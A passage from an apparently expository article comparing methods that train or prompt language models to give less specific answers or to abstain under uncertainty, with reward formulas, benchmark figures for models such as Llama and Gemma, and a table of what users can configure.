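*InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) addresses the opposite problem. When asked where Barack Obama was born, a model may answer "the United States" even though it knows he was born in Honolulu. In the first stage of training, if the model's answer is correct but general, it is trained to give a more specific correct one. If the answer is wrong, it is trained to say that it doesn't know. In the second stage, a correct answer at level *j* receives a reward of 1/√*j*, where level 1 is the most specific. Abstaining receives 0 and a wrong answer receives −1.

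With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on GRANOLA rose from 61% to 75%, and the informativeness score rose from 53 to 64. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 54% to 70%, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 54% to 47%.

The two training methods treat partial knowledge differently. Suppose a composer was born in Munich and a model answers "Berlin". InFact's first stage teaches the model to say "I don't know", which discards the correct country. Ellinger and Groh's method teaches it to say "Germany" if enough of its samples agree on the country. If a model says "Germany", InFact may teach it to say "Munich" without checking whether it had any knowledge of the city. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can train a model to abstain when its answer was partly correct.

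InFact's reward in the second stage does favour back-off in principle, but which level scores highest depends on the formula. For composer A, with the town, country and continent as levels 1 to 3, the expected reward is −0.40 for Munich, 0.37 for Germany and 0.45 for Europe, so the continent scores highest. With the same model certainty, Ellinger and Groh's utility is higher for Germany (0.20) than for Europe (0.09). The level of a trained model's answer therefore reflects what its designers rewarded as well as what it knows.

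InFact's levels are also not always taxonomic. Two thirds of its training questions, such as which awards someone has received, have several correct answers, and a longer list counts as a more informative level. This may have taught the models to write longer answers. In a sample of 200 mistakes, 13% were answers significantly longer than the original model's, and the team suspects that the models learned to treat length as a sign of information.

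### What the methods measure and what a user can set

None of these methods reads a signal of certainty from the model's hidden states:

| Method | Measure of certainty or support | Source of the general answer | What a user can set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Abstraction | Confidence the model states for each version | The same model | Confidence threshold or target error rate |
| Huang and colleagues | Support in the available evidence | A language model | Thresholds or limit on unsupported claims |
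| Jiang and colleagues | Agreement among samples | A language model that describes a set of answers | Target error rate |
| DRAG | Agreement among samples | A language model that combines the answers | Number of samples |
| Ellinger and Groh | Agreement among samples and token probabilities, in training only | The calendar, Wikidata and GRANOLA's answers | Required agreement, before training |
| InFact | Correctness of the answer, in training only | A list of correct answers | Rewards, before training |

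The trained models are a partial exception, because they choose the level without outside help. When Gemma answers "April 1991" instead of giving a day, something in its hidden states must have led it to stop at the month. That something could be separate estimates of certainty for the day and the month, a general signal of how familiar the person is, or a learned tendency for certain types of question. Ellinger and Groh evaluated only the answers, so their results do not distinguish between these possibilities.

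Users have the most control when the threshold is outside the model. With Selective Abstraction, they could set a high threshold for medical questions and a low one for trivia without retraining the model. This makes answers slower, and a biography from gpt-oss-120b took 281 seconds instead of 109. A model trained to give more general answers is as fast as any other, but its level of caution is fixed during training.

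Putting the threshold in the prompt would be simpler than either. Goren and colleagues told two models to include only information they were at least 10%, 50% or 90% confident about, but the number made no consistent difference to risk or coverage. A general instruction can work better. When Ellinger and Groh asked untrained models to give a broader answer if they were unsure of the details, Gemma's utility on places rose from 19 to 33, higher than with any other method they tried. For Ministral, the same instruction lowered utility from −12 to −25.
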